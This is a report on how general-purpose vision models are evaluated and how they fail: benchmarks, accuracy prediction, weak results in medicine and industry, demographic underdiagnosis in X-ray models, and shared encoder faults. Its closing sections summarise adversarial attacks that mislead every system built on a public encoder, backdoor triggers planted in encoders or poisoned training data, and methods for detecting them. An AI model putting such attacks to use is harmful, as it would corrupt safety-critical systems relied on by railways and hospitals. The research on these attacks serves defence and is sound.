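Roboflow100-VL comes closer to practical work. Its seven categories are aerial images, documents, plants and animals, industry, medicine, sports and "other". It includes scientific names, acronyms, X-rays and thermal images, and models must tell paper from soft plastic or a "block" from a "set" in volleyball. Robicheaux and colleagues sorted the datasets on Roboflow's site by how many stars users had given them, then discarded those with common classes, watermarks or only one main object per picture. The resulting test is demanding, but it over-represents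 tasks popular with people who upload datasets. The researchers also acknowledge that they could not easily verify the labels in specialised fields such as medicine.

Labelling, reviewing and preparing the 100 datasets took 1,693 hours, or about 17 hours each, although people had already labelled most of the pictures. At that rate, one person would need about 25 years of full-time work to prepare the 2,995 tasks needed to bring the limit down to 0.1%, and the tasks would still have to be a random sample.

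*VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests for undesirable behaviour as well as ability. Its items cover safety (990), hallucination (1,218), fairness (5,008), privacy (200) and robustness to inputs deliberately altered to cause errors (1,523). The safety items are requests to describe harmful videos and help with what they show. The fairness items cover stereotypes and decisions such as hiring. In the privacy items, the model tries to work out a car's location, for example its postcode, from video filmed from the car. A model that could not do this would get a good privacy score even if it could recognise a neighbour's face.

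Potter and colleagues tested 19 general-purpose vision models. Larger models hallucinated less but were less fair and better at working out locations, while size made no difference to safety. InternVL2.5-78B, which anyone can download, had the highest average score, around 73 out of 100. But every downloadable model in the test produced harmful content significantly more often than the closed commercial ones. Someone who chose a model by its average score could therefore pick a relatively unsafe one.

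### Can any benchmark measure general ability?

Raji and colleagues argue that adding more tests will not solve the problem. They compare general benchmarks with a museum in a *Sesame Street* picture book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a room for carrots and another for things found on a wall, but the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

A benchmark is a set of data and a way of scoring the answers. This works well for a task that someone can specify, such as turning recorded speech into text, because people can check whether the test recordings resemble those the system will process. "Visual understanding" has no such specification, so nobody can check whether a set of pictures represents it. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, meaning that a test may not measure what its name suggests.

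Raji and colleagues find that benchmarks are "samples of convenience" rather than systematic selections. GLUE's developers chose the tasks for this well-known language benchmark from 30 proposals gathered in an informal survey of colleagues. They dropped some because of licences or awkward file formats, and others because existing models already did too well on them. ImageNet's categories came from an English dictionary database built for another purpose. About 45% of its pictures came from the United States, and roughly 1% each from China and India. Searching in Hindi instead of English would have produced quite different pictures of weddings, and even spices.

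Raji and colleagues reject adding more datasets as a remedy, because each new one would also come from particular people and places. They still consider benchmarks useful for concrete, limited tasks. For learning about a model's broader behaviour, they recommend audits, deliberate attempts to make it fail and close study of its errors.

*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that benchmarks contain only questions with known answers, and that a system can answer them correctly in many ways that don't require general intelligence.

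Other papers are more hopeful. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which predates the museum argument, proposes that benchmark designers measure how closely success on their benchmark tracks success on a range of real-world tasks. If the link were strong, it would matter less that nobody could define general ability. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests testing systems in randomly generated worlds that share only some regularities. The tests would then no longer be chosen for convenience, but they would not be a sample of the tasks that museums, shops and railways want done. The proposal also leaves many details of the benchmark open.

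Gains on a benchmark may not carry over to practical tasks. Robicheaux and colleagues trained two generations of YOLO, a popular object detector, on each of the 100 practical datasets in Roboflow100-VL. The newer generation's small version scored 46.9 on COCO, a standard test with common objects, compared with 45.0 for the older one, but both scored 56.2 on Roboflow100-VL. The other two sizes also improved on COCO but barely improved on Roboflow100-VL.

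Raji and colleagues are therefore right that a high score does not establish general ability. But a deployer has a narrower question, such as whether a model will find cracks in rails, and a benchmark suite might help answer it even if the suite does not measure general ability. How much it helps depends on how well people can predict a model's results on a new task from its results on old ones.

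### Measuring abilities and predicting from them

One approach is to measure the abilities that tasks require. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried this with 15 language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to "5+". They then had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales.

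One method defines a model's ability on a scale as the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a new question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question requires 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. An average score would give neither this prediction nor the reason for it.

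For their main results, the researchers trained a small program for each model to predict its success from the ratings and a score for how easy the answer was to guess. They tested the program on pairs of questions, one the model had answered correctly and one it had not, and measured how often the program gave the correctly answered question the higher chance of success. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

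| Questions the program had to predict | Correct order in such pairs | Average gap between predicted and actual success rates |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks it had trained on | 84% | 1 percentage point |
| From new tasks | 81% | 2 points |
| From entirely new benchmarks | 75% | 4 points |

The last row is the closest to an unforeseen use. A gap of 4 points is small enough for the program to help estimate how often a model will succeed over many questions. But in a quarter of the pairs, the program ranked the failure above the success, so it is a poor way to decide which individual answers to trust. It also did worse for some of the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, it ordered 85% of pairs correctly on familiar tasks but only 71% on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think a wider range of questions, including more very hard ones, would improve the predictions.

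*Nature* published the work in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*. The work covers only text, and the researchers list image-processing systems among its omissions. A version for vision would need scales for demands such as small objects, poor light or partly hidden targets. A person or a model would also have to rate each picture on those scales, and a model that overlooks a hairline crack would presumably rate the photograph as easy.

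Abilities are also only part of what matters for safety. CLIP could recognise children, but it labelled many of them as criminals or animals when "child" was not on the list of possible labels. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for measuring propensities, or what a model tends to do, alongside capabilities.

### Predicting accuracy from a description

A user with a new task might prefer to describe it and receive an estimate of the model's accuracy. *LOVM* (Zohar, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on 35 models, mostly versions of CLIP, and 23 datasets. The user describes the task and lists the labels. A language model then writes 50 image captions and a list of synonyms for each label, such as "cracked rail".

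The method relies on the fact that CLIP places pictures and captions in the same space, so the captions' embeddings can stand in for those of missing pictures. If the captions for "cracked rail" and "intact rail" lie close together, the model will probably confuse the pictures too. The researchers calculated several such scores and combined them in a linear formula:

p = w·s + b

Here p is the predicted accuracy and s is the list of scores. The weights w and the constant b come from fitting the formula to other models and datasets for which the accuracy is known.

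The predictions differed from the true accuracy by 14 percentage points on average. Using the model's ImageNet score instead gave an average error of 22 points, so the description helped. The predictions accounted for just over half of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.55). But if a railway received an estimate of 85%, an error of average size would put the true accuracy at 71% or 99%, and some errors would be larger.

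The method was less useful for choosing a model. The researchers used it to pick the five most accurate of the 35 models for each dataset. ImageNet scores alone identified 45% of them, and adding the caption scores raised this only to 46%. A random choice would identify 14%.

Zohar and colleagues left out detection and segmentation, so their results don't apply directly to a model such as SAM 3. A description of the task is also likely to omit whatever makes the user's pictures unusual, such as mud on the lens. A forecast of overall accuracy doesn't show which groups of people will suffer most of the errors.

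Users who have pictures but no labels can try other methods. Zohar and colleagues cite several, including some that compare the answers of different models. Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question with the same accuracy a, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of pictures on which they agree is:

A = a² + (1 − a)²

If two equally accurate crack detectors make independent mistakes and agree on 82% of the pictures, each is 90% accurate, assuming they do better than guessing. This estimate requires no labels. But if both models miss the same cracks because snow has filled them, they will agree on those pictures, and their shared mistakes will raise the estimate. Models trained on similar captions are likely to share mistakes. Many versions of CLIP, for example, have trouble with the word "not". Comparing models is therefore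 more useful as a warning. If two models disagree on 30% of the pictures, at least one of them must be wrong on 15% or more of all the pictures.

### Listing uses and harms in advance

Experts can also try to anticipate a model's uses, as OpenAI did for CLIP. Its model card rules out surveillance and facial recognition however well the model performs, on the grounds that testing norms and checks to ensure fair use are lacking. Unlike tests of particular tasks, ruling out a whole class of uses covers kinds of surveillance that nobody has invented yet.

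OpenAI correctly foresaw this use of CLIP, but Verkada still built its camera search on an open-source version of the model. The model card also puts every deployed use out of scope, commercial or not, so it doesn't help deployers tell a dangerous use from a harmless one. The page that carries the card for one version of CLIP shows about 6.4 million downloads in a month.

Potter and colleagues wrote their safety tests from a list of harms. They took its 27 specific categories for video-to-text models from sources such as company policies and earlier benchmarks, and added risks particular to video. Such a list helps testers remember known problems, but it is less likely to include a harm that no company has yet had to write a policy about.

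A language model could produce a much longer list in a few minutes, but it may have similar blind spots. When Robicheaux and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write instructions for labelling their datasets, it often ignored the example pictures and relied on the class names. When those names were uninformative, its instructions were sometimes too vague to be useful. A model asked to list uses of a crack detector may likewise suggest obvious ones, such as inspecting bridges and pavements, and miss an unusual local use that causes trouble.

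A method ecologists use to estimate animal populations could give a rough idea of how many harms such lists miss. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later count how many of a second catch carry marks. Suppose a panel of experts lists 40 harms, a language model lists 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The model's list includes half of the experts' harms, so if the two lists are independent, it presumably includes about half of all harms. The total would then be about 40 × 50 / 20 = 100. Together the lists contain 70, which leaves about 30 that neither includes.

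The real number of harms would probably be higher than this estimate. The language model has learned from what experts write, so the model and the experts will tend to list the same well-known harms, and this large overlap lowers the estimate. The count also treats an insulting photo tag and a derailment as one harm each, so it does not measure how serious the missing harms are.

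## How the models perform in specialised fields

Tests in medicine, industry and other narrow fields give some idea of how general-purpose vision models perform on pictures unlike most of their training data. The models often do poorly when given only the typed name of an object to find. A few marked examples can help a great deal, and the newest chat models appear to find objects much better than those of a year ago.

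### Twenty small tasks

*DetPO* (Gare, Peri and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors and chat models on 20 of the datasets in Roboflow100-VL. The models had to draw a box around every object of the listed kinds. A box's score is the area it shares with the true box divided by the total area the two boxes cover, so identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0.

The software then ranks the boxes by the model's confidence and works down the list, calculating the share of boxes that are right as the model finds more of the objects. It does this for ten minimum overlaps, from 0.50 to 0.95, and averages the results into a score out of 100. The same placement error can lower the score more when the object is small. A box 4 pixels too far left has an overlap of 0.92 if the object is 100 pixels square, but 0.67 if it is 20 pixels square. The first box passes nine of the ten minimums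 and the second passes four, though either box would be good enough for an inspector who only needs to know where to look.

Robicheaux and colleagues organised a 2025 contest on the same 20 datasets, and the last row below comes from the winning team. "Ten examples" means ten marked objects of each kind.

| Model and what it received | Aerial | Documents | Plants and animals | Industry | Medicine | Sports | All 20 |
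|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, names only | 28.5 | 5.1 | 33.7 | 12.8 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 16.8 |
| SAM 3, names only | 32.3 | 15.3 | 17.1 | 13.8 | 2.0 | 14.2 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, names, instructions and example images | 27.0 | 26.7 | 31.3 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 26.9 | 23.8 |
| Grounding DINO, fine-tuned on ten examples | 39.9 | 34.5 | 45.7 | 37.8 | 23.3 | 26.3 | 33.4 |
| BEATON, contest winner | 51.3 | 46.6 | 55.8 | 62.3 | 42.8 | 41.7 | 50.1 |

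Without fine-tuning, the models were almost useless on the medical datasets. They did best on aerial pictures and pictures of plants and animals, which are probably more common online than X-rays.

One of the 20 datasets shows fishplates, the metal bars that join two lengths of rail. Qwen3-VL, an open chat model, classified 98% of the sound fishplates as defective. A railway that relied on it would send an inspector to nearly every joint. In another dataset, the same model identified almost none of the young wild boar and usually classified them as adults. A biologist who used it to count piglets might conclude that the boar had stopped breeding.

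### Newer chat models

Roboflow, the company that hosts these datasets, also runs its own test of chat models. In July, *GPT 5.6 Sol is the best "vision" model OpenAI ever released* (Skalski, 2026) reported object detection scores of 13.8 for GPT-5.5 and 46.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By late October, Roboflow's *Object Detection Benchmark* (2026) listed GPT-6 Astra at 82.1, Gemini 4 Argon at 82.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra at 84.7. These three models were given only the names of the objects to find.

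For these scores, any box with an overlap of at least 0.50 counted. Averaged over the ten minimum overlaps used in the table above, the three models scored 59.1, 67.0 and 63.6. These averages are still far above Gemini 3 Pro's 23.8, but the pictures are different and may be easier. Skalski also used a version of the test that Roboflow had not yet released, so changes to the test may account for some of the increase since July.

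The tasks are practical, such as finding hot spots on solar panels or counting pills. But in four of the five examples that Roboflow publishes, the prompt names a single kind of object and the picture contains at least 15 of them. An owner of solar panels also needs to know how often the model reports a hot spot on a panel that has none, the kind of mistake Qwen3-VL made with fishplates. A hospital can't learn much from the test about how well the model handles X-rays, either.

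### Streets and satellite images

The best-known measurements for driving come from Cityscapes, a set of street scenes on which SAM 3 scored 65.2 and a trained specialist model scored 84.2. Carion and colleagues report 44.2 for APE, an earlier general model that also accepts typed categories. General models have therefore improved a lot but still score well below the specialist.

The score measures how well the predicted and true areas overlap, averaged across categories. Because it depends on area, it is a poor guide to some dangers. A pedestrian 100 metres away takes up about a hundredth as many pixels as one 10 metres away, so a model could miss most distant pedestrians with little effect on its score.

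SAM 3 performs worse on satellite and aerial images than its row in the table might suggest. Dabaja and Celik (2026), in *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above*, tested it on such images without fine-tuning and found that it performed poorly when prompted with text alone. It still beat every other general model they tested on both benchmarks, and its accuracy rose sharply when they also marked one true example in the picture. A mapping agency could reasonably choose SAM 3 over the others and still find its results too poor to use.

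### SAM 3 on medical images

Models that outline whatever object a user names often fail on medical terms, so a doctor may not be able to outline a tumour by typing its name. *More than Segmentation* (2025) tested SAM 3 on images and video of robotic surgery, using the names of instruments such as "Bipolar Forceps", and reports poor results. The researchers also tried marking each instrument with a point or a box. Boxes consistently worked better than points on still images, but the researchers took both from the correct annotations, whereas a surgeon would have to draw them.

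*OPTED* (2026) describes photographs of eyes with trachoma, an infection that can cause blindness. The prompts "conjunctiva" and "everted eyelid conjunctiva" produced no outlines in early tests, but "Inner surface of eyelid with red tissue" worked, with an average confidence of 0.873. That number is the model's own estimate, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with a doctor's outlines.

Using simpler words in a prompt doesn't always help. In *Eye image segmentation using visual and concept prompts* (2026), SAM 3 returned nothing for "iris" or for "sclera", the white of the eye. With points or boxes instead of words, the older SAM 2 did better than SAM 3 and was faster.

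Further training on medical images can remove much of this difficulty. The developers of *Medical SAM3* (2026) fine-tuned the whole model and compared it with the original, giving both only the name of the target. They measured the results with the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × |P ∩ T| / (|P| + |T|)

Here P is the area the model outlines, T is the true area and P ∩ T is the area they share. A perfect outline scores 100%. A model that outlines exactly half of a tumour and nothing else scores 67%, so a respectable score does not rule out a serious omission.

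Fine-tuning raised the score on images of glands from 68.9% to 88.2%, and on breast cancer tissue from 16.3% to 43.8%, which is still poor. Both test sets came from collections that the developers had also used for training. The results are more impressive on two datasets of polyps, growths on the lining of the bowel, which the developers had kept out of training. The original SAM 3 failed badly on these, while the fine-tuned model scored 87.9% and 86.1%.

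### Chest X-rays and missed patients

The strongest counter-evidence comes from chest X-rays. The review *Language-Guided Segmentation of Medical Images* reports that several models detect diseases in these images about as well as radiologists, without labelled examples of those diseases. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* describes expert or near-expert accuracy in radiology and ophthalmology, sometimes without task-specific labels.

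However, these models had learned from medical images. One public collection alone pairs more than 370,000 chest X-rays with radiologists' reports, so researchers could train a model on X-rays and text much as OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures and captions. The models are zero-shot for a particular disease, but they were trained on many images from the same field. Few industries have such a large collection of images with expert descriptions.

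Good average accuracy can also hide large differences between patients. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, a chest X-ray model, on about 859,000 images from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The study also compared it with three radiologists on 666 images for three conditions. CheXzero gave a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it between 91.7% and 93.8% of the time, depending on the condition, which was as good as the radiologists or better.

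The researchers then measured underdiagnosis, which here means calling a sick patient healthy, and compared its rate between groups. The differences by sex, age and race were consistently larger for CheXzero than for the radiologists. In the largest American dataset, the model underdiagnosed women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40 more often than other patients, and the rate was especially high for Black women.

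The researchers also tested the model on findings it had seen no labelled examples of, which is the closest of their tests to an unforeseen use. They chose 48 findings from a Spanish dataset that each had more than 100 cases and on which the model worked fairly well overall. Miss rates for women and men differed by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of the findings, and by 24.1 points for multiple nodules. Miss rates for patients over 80 and patients aged 18 to 40 differed by more than 20 points for 45 of the 48. The most extreme figures may rest on very few patients. The difference between the age groups was 100 points for tracheostomy tubes, which had 163 cases across all ages.

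One possible reason is that a single threshold does not suit every group. Suppose the model labels patients sick if they score above 0.5, and equally ill patients score about 0.55 in one group and 0.45 in another. The model will miss more sick people in the second group and raise more false alarms in the first. Yang and colleagues found that groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis, which fits this explanation.

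The researchers also trained a simple head on CheXzero's embeddings and found that it could predict a patient's sex, age and, less accurately, race. Radiologists were barely better than chance at guessing race from the same X-rays. The model may therefore be using clues that doctors do not notice, but the experiment does not prove that these clues cause the missed diagnoses. Disease could also be easier to see in some groups of patients than in others, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the radiologists saw the same images.

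General chat models can show similar differences. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. The researchers found ten statistically significant differences in accuracy between groups with basic prompts, and none when they asked the models to reason step by step. This is encouraging, but a difference too small to be significant in 286 cases could still affect many patients in a large hospital.

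### Why narrow fields are difficult

Part of the explanation is how often a model has met a concept in training. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied 34 models and five training datasets. They found that zero-shot performance rose roughly with the logarithm of a concept's frequency:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(n)

Each tenfold increase in the number of training pictures that show a concept adds the same number of percentage points to the model's accuracy on it. If the gain is 10 points, a model with 40% accuracy on a concept with 1,000 pictures would need 10,000 pictures to reach 50% and a million to reach 70%, but the internet may never contain a million photographs of cracked fishplates.

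The trend remained when the researchers allowed for how closely the training and test pictures resembled each other. But it is a correlation across many concepts, and concepts that are rare online may also be hard to see. Carion and colleagues tested the effect of data more directly with SAM 3. They trained a version without pictures from their food and drink collection, then added such pictures in increasing amounts, and its performance on food and drink improved. Labels checked by other AI models were eventually about as useful as labels checked by people. This result may be harder to repeat with eye diseases, because the checking models would need to recognise them.

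Vocabulary matters as well as frequency, since a model may recognise something by its appearance but not by the name experts use. SAM 3 could outline the inside of an eyelid when the prompt described its appearance, so its main problem there was vocabulary. Roboflow100-VL contains many specialist terms, including the acronyms "DIP" and "MCP". Of all the causes, this is the easiest to fix, because a user can try a plain description in a few seconds. However, the user needs pictures with known answers to check whether it works.

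Unfamiliar sensors pose a different problem, because rewording the prompt doesn't change the image. A thermal camera records heat, so a warm engine may look brighter than a white wall, and much of what a model has learned about colour and shadow no longer applies. Gare and colleagues show a thermal street scene in which Qwen3-VL drew many overlapping boxes in the wrong places.

Small details can disappear when software shrinks an image before the model processes it. A photograph of a rail might be 4,000 pixels wide and contain a crack 3 pixels across. If the software shrinks the photograph to 1,000 pixels wide, the crack becomes less than one pixel wide and blends into the metal around it.

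Sending the full picture can cause other problems. Skalski found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes drew neat rows of boxes nowhere near the objects. OpenAI confirmed that the model becomes less stable on images of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels or more, especially when it does less reasoning. Skalski suggests shrinking or cropping such images. Cropping is safer for a crack detector, but splitting a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photograph into crops 1,000 pixels square turns one request into 12.

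Chat models have a further weakness because they write the position of every box as text. More objects require a longer answer, with more chances to omit an object or get a number wrong. The coordinate format also affects the score. GPT-5.6 lost about 15 points when Skalski asked for coordinates in a format that didn't suit it, with the same pictures and objects.

### What a few examples can recover

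Ten labelled objects of each kind raised Grounding DINO's score from 16.8 to 33.4 across the 20 datasets, and from 0.4 to 23.3 in medicine. The contest winner reached 42.8 in medicine. A general model that fails at a task zero-shot may therefore still be able to do it with a few labelled examples, so a company that can label ten objects of each kind has good reason to do so.

More labels improve results further. On all 100 datasets, Robicheaux and colleagues scored 33.3 with Grounding DINO fine-tuned on ten examples, and between 54.9 and 56.5 with small YOLO detectors trained on the complete training sets. For a factory that will look for the same defect every day, the older approach of collecting and labelling data still works much better than using ten examples.

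General training helps more in some fields than in others. In aerial images, fine-tuned Grounding DINO scored 31.8 from ten examples, compared with 18.2 for the best small YOLO detector. In medicine, the scores were 17.9 and 15.9, so the general model's ability to recognise medical objects seems to have come mostly from the ten examples rather than from its earlier training.

Putting the examples in a prompt is easier than fine-tuning, but Gare and colleagues found that chat models made poor use of them on the same 20 datasets.

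| Chat model | Names only | With written instructions | With instructions and example images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, small version | 4.6 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, larger version | 10.7 | 11.9 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.9 | 23.0 | 23.9 |

The example images lowered both Qwen models' scores and helped Gemini only slightly, so Gare and colleagues used the examples to improve the written instructions instead. The model first describes an object from the examples and uses its description to search the training pictures. It then reviews its worst mistakes, adding details to exclude false detections and removing details that made it miss real objects. In one case it dropped "black jersey" from the description of a volleyball move, because players in other colours make the move too. It repeats the process until its results stop improving.

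Finally, a model checks whether each proposed box contains the object, which gives a better confidence score. The complete method raised Qwen3-VL from 11.9 to 21.6 and Gemini 3 Pro from 23.8 to 26.3. It barely helped with medical images, probably because the models' first attempts were too poor to learn from.

Checking the boxes also reduced false detections but increased the number of missed objects. That suits someone searching a photo album, but a railway might prefer more false detections and fewer missed objects. Even after these changes, Qwen3-VL recognised at most 12% of sound fishplates as sound.

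SAM 3 performs much better with an example than with text alone, provided the user marks the example in the image being processed. In Carion and colleagues' tests on ODinW13, a suite of mostly common objects, it scored 63.1 with text and 82.2 with a marked example. *Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images* (2026) also reports a substantial improvement when researchers marked one lesion in a scan and asked the model to find the others. Adding the lesion's name usually helped a little more, although it slightly reduced accuracy for strokes in one dataset.

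Marking an example suits a biologist who wants to outline a hundred birds in one photograph and can draw a box around the first. It doesn't help a railway find out whether a photograph contains a crack, because someone would have to find the crack before marking it, and most of the photographs have none. Carion and colleagues tested marked examples only on pictures that contained the object, so their results don't measure false alarms on sound rails.

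### Whether general rankings carry over

The model with the best general score may not be the best in a specialised field, which matters to users who cannot test several models. SAM 3 beat Grounding DINO by 54.1 to 3.3 on Meta's benchmark but was slightly behind on Roboflow100-VL. After fine-tuning on ten examples, SAM 3 led there too, by 36.5 to 33.7. Some of the difference between the two benchmarks comes from scoring, since Meta ignores results with a confidence below 0.5 and Roboflow100-VL does not.

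The ranking also depends on the field. In Gare and colleagues' 20 datasets, SAM 3 scored three times as high as Grounding DINO on documents but about half as high on plants and animals. So a museum with scanned letters and a biologist with forest cameras would need different models.

Differences in testing can change how models rank. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Roboflow100-VL, Robicheaux and colleagues report 5.6 in one table and 13.3 in another, while Carion and colleagues report 11.6. The small version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 7.7, so it ranks above or below Gemini depending on which Gemini score is used.

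A large improvement between generations is more likely to carry over to specialised fields than a narrow lead. Given only the names of objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 15.5 on the 20 datasets and Gemini 3 Pro scored 21.9. Both still scored very low in medicine. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.9 there from names alone, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.6 even with instructions and example images.

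## Faults passed on to every system built on the same model

Whichever general model a railway chooses, other organisations have probably built on it too. A fault in the model's encoder could affect the railway's crack detector, a museum's photo search and a hospital's software at the same time, even though different teams built and tested them.

### Many heads on one encoder

Suppose several systems use the same encoder f, and system i adds its own head h_i. Its answer to a picture x is then:

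y_i = h_i(f(x))

The head may be a small classifier fitted to labelled photographs, a set of typed labels or the language model inside a chat model. In each case it receives only the embedding f(x), so it has to treat two pictures with exactly the same embedding alike. Training the head for longer cannot change this, and neither can building a new head years after the encoder's release.

Usually the embeddings are close but not identical. For a simple head that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, the results for pictures x and x′ can differ only by a limited amount:

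|w·f(x) − w·f(x′)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖

Here w is the list of weights, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. If the embeddings are close together, the head needs large weights to tell the pictures apart. A change that moves an embedding a long way can cause errors in many heads at once, but a head that gives zero weight to the changed numbers will give the same answer as before.

These faults can have physical consequences. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on robots and self-driving vehicles, explains that a machine that misidentifies an object may then make an unsafe plan and carry it out. The survey warns that weaknesses in encoders such as CLIP spread to all the systems that use them. Such spread is most likely when deployers leave the encoder unchanged, since fine-tuning gives each system its own version.

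### Altered images that mislead many systems at once

In an adversarial attack, someone changes an image so slightly that people are unlikely to notice, but enough to make a model give a wrong answer. Many earlier attacks were designed for a particular task, but when systems share a public encoder, an attacker can study the encoder and may not need to know what the systems do.

In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) distinguish robustness (reliability under ordinary changes such as blurring or compression) from security (reliability when someone is trying to cause an error). They tested both on a small version of DINOv2 with one head for classification and another for segmentation. In the security tests, the deliberate alterations to the images typically changed a pixel's values by about 1% of their full range.

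| Change to the images | Classification score | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Blurring | 94.5 | 80.3 |
| Turning upside down | 87.9 | 61.0 |
| Attack designed for the segmentation head | 40.6 | 9.2 |
| Attack on the encoder alone | 0.1 | 11.6 |

The attack on the encoder damaged segmentation nearly as much as the attack designed for segmentation, and damaged classification far more. A team that tested only blurred and flipped pictures would conclude that the system was fairly reliable. Similar attacks cut CLIP's zero-shot accuracy from 56% to 0.03% and also harmed image retrieval, captioning and question answering. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari report comparable effects across five tasks, including depth estimation, in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*.

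Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of systems that other teams had built on CLIP, in *As Firm As Their Foundations*. They altered images using only public CLIP encoders, then gave the images to more than 20 models covering four tasks. The table shows one model per task, all tested on images altered with the same CLIP encoder.

| Task | Example | Score on original images | Score on altered images |
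|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | SAN | 54.1 | 6.1 |
| Detection, categories used in training | Detic | 51.1 | 20.1 |
| Detection, new categories | Detic | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| Captioning | LLaVA | 106.9 | 57.0 |
| Answering questions | LLaVA | 54.1 | 37.6 |

Across the six detectors, the most effective attack left 29% of normal performance on familiar categories and 14% on new ones. Hu and colleagues expected this difference because the detectors depend more heavily on CLIP's general training to recognise new categories. The attack therefore did more damage to the ability that lets people use a model for unforeseen tasks.

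The two question-answering models kept about 67% of their performance on average. This figure may overstate how well they still recognized the pictures, because such models can sometimes guess an answer from the question without relying much on the picture. A model that answers "yellow" when asked the color of a banana will often be right even if it can't make out the banana.

The attack also worked on models that used a different version of CLIP from the attacker's. In one example, several systems shown a picture of a dog reported a person who wasn't there. An operator who compared their answers might have taken the agreement as confirmation.

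*From Pretrain to Pain* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in video across 24 tasks. When the task was to find when an action starts and ends, three systems with an unchanged public encoder scored about 50 on ordinary videos and less than 0.5 on altered ones. AdaTAD, which fine-tunes the encoder, fell from 53.2 to 3.1 under the most damaging version of the attack. On 20 other tasks, the alterations turned an average of 42% of one chat model's correct answers into wrong ones.

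Commercial chat models were vulnerable too. Lu and colleagues used a public encoder, SigLIP, to alter the videos, with changes up to twice as large. The altered videos reversed 48.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers about actions and 33.3% of GPT-5 mini's. Newer models may behave differently.

The amount of fine-tuning makes a large difference to how well attacks on the original model work on its copies. Pulfer and colleagues altered images using the original DINOv2 and tested them on fine-tuned copies. Accuracy was 0.2% with no fine-tuning, 10.4% after LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, and 92.4% after full fine-tuning. AdaTAD also trains relatively few parameters, which may be why its fine-tuning gave so little protection. A railway that fully fine-tunes its crack detector may therefore gain some security as well as accuracy, at least against attackers who have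 only the original encoder.

All these attacks changed digital files, so the danger depends on who can supply the images. A website that accepts uploads is more exposed than a hospital whose X-ray machine sends pictures directly to the software. Pulfer and colleagues report that resizing or flipping an image weakens their attack. But Li and colleagues list attacks that require no access to the file because they alter physical objects, such as road signs.

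### Hidden triggers in released encoders

An attacker can also tamper with the encoder. In a backdoor attack, the encoder behaves normally unless a picture contains a trigger, such as a small patch or a faint pattern across the whole image. The trigger moves the embedding to a place the attacker chose. A crack detector built on such an encoder could pass every ordinary test and still label a cracked rail "intact" whenever the trigger appeared.

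An attacker can release a tampered encoder or plant images on the internet for a developer to collect as training data. *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024) cites an experiment in which altering 0.01% of the training data was enough. That would be 40,000 image-text pairs in a collection as large as CLIP's, although the share an attacker needs may change with the size of the collection.

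Training a head on clean photographs does not reliably remove a trigger, because those photographs never activate it. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to look for triggers in the encoder without a head or labelled images. It reports high accuracy in a test on over 400 encoders containing triggers. The test shows that some triggers can be detected, but it does not estimate how many encoders on public websites contain one.

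Other methods check each picture as it arrives. Many need the encoder's training data, or at least similar images, which a deployer often doesn't have. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by covering a picture one small square at a time and recording how its embedding changes. The embedding of a normal picture changes gradually. If the picture contains a trigger, the embedding hardly changes at first, then jumps once the squares cover enough of the trigger to disable it. The software flags the picture if the embeddings fall into more than one group.

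Huang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods, including on CLIP and a chat model. But the standard settings divide each picture into 256 squares and use the first three-quarters of the sequence, so the encoder must process about 190 versions of every picture. The deployer also has to choose how strict the grouping should be, since a stricter setting catches more triggers but flags more harmless pictures.

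### Visual details that the encoder misses

Some shared faults occur without an attacker. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for pictures that look different to people but that CLIP encodes as similar. The researchers selected pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 between their CLIP embeddings but below 0.6 between their DINOv2 embeddings. They then wrote simple questions about the differences, such as whether a dog was facing left or right.

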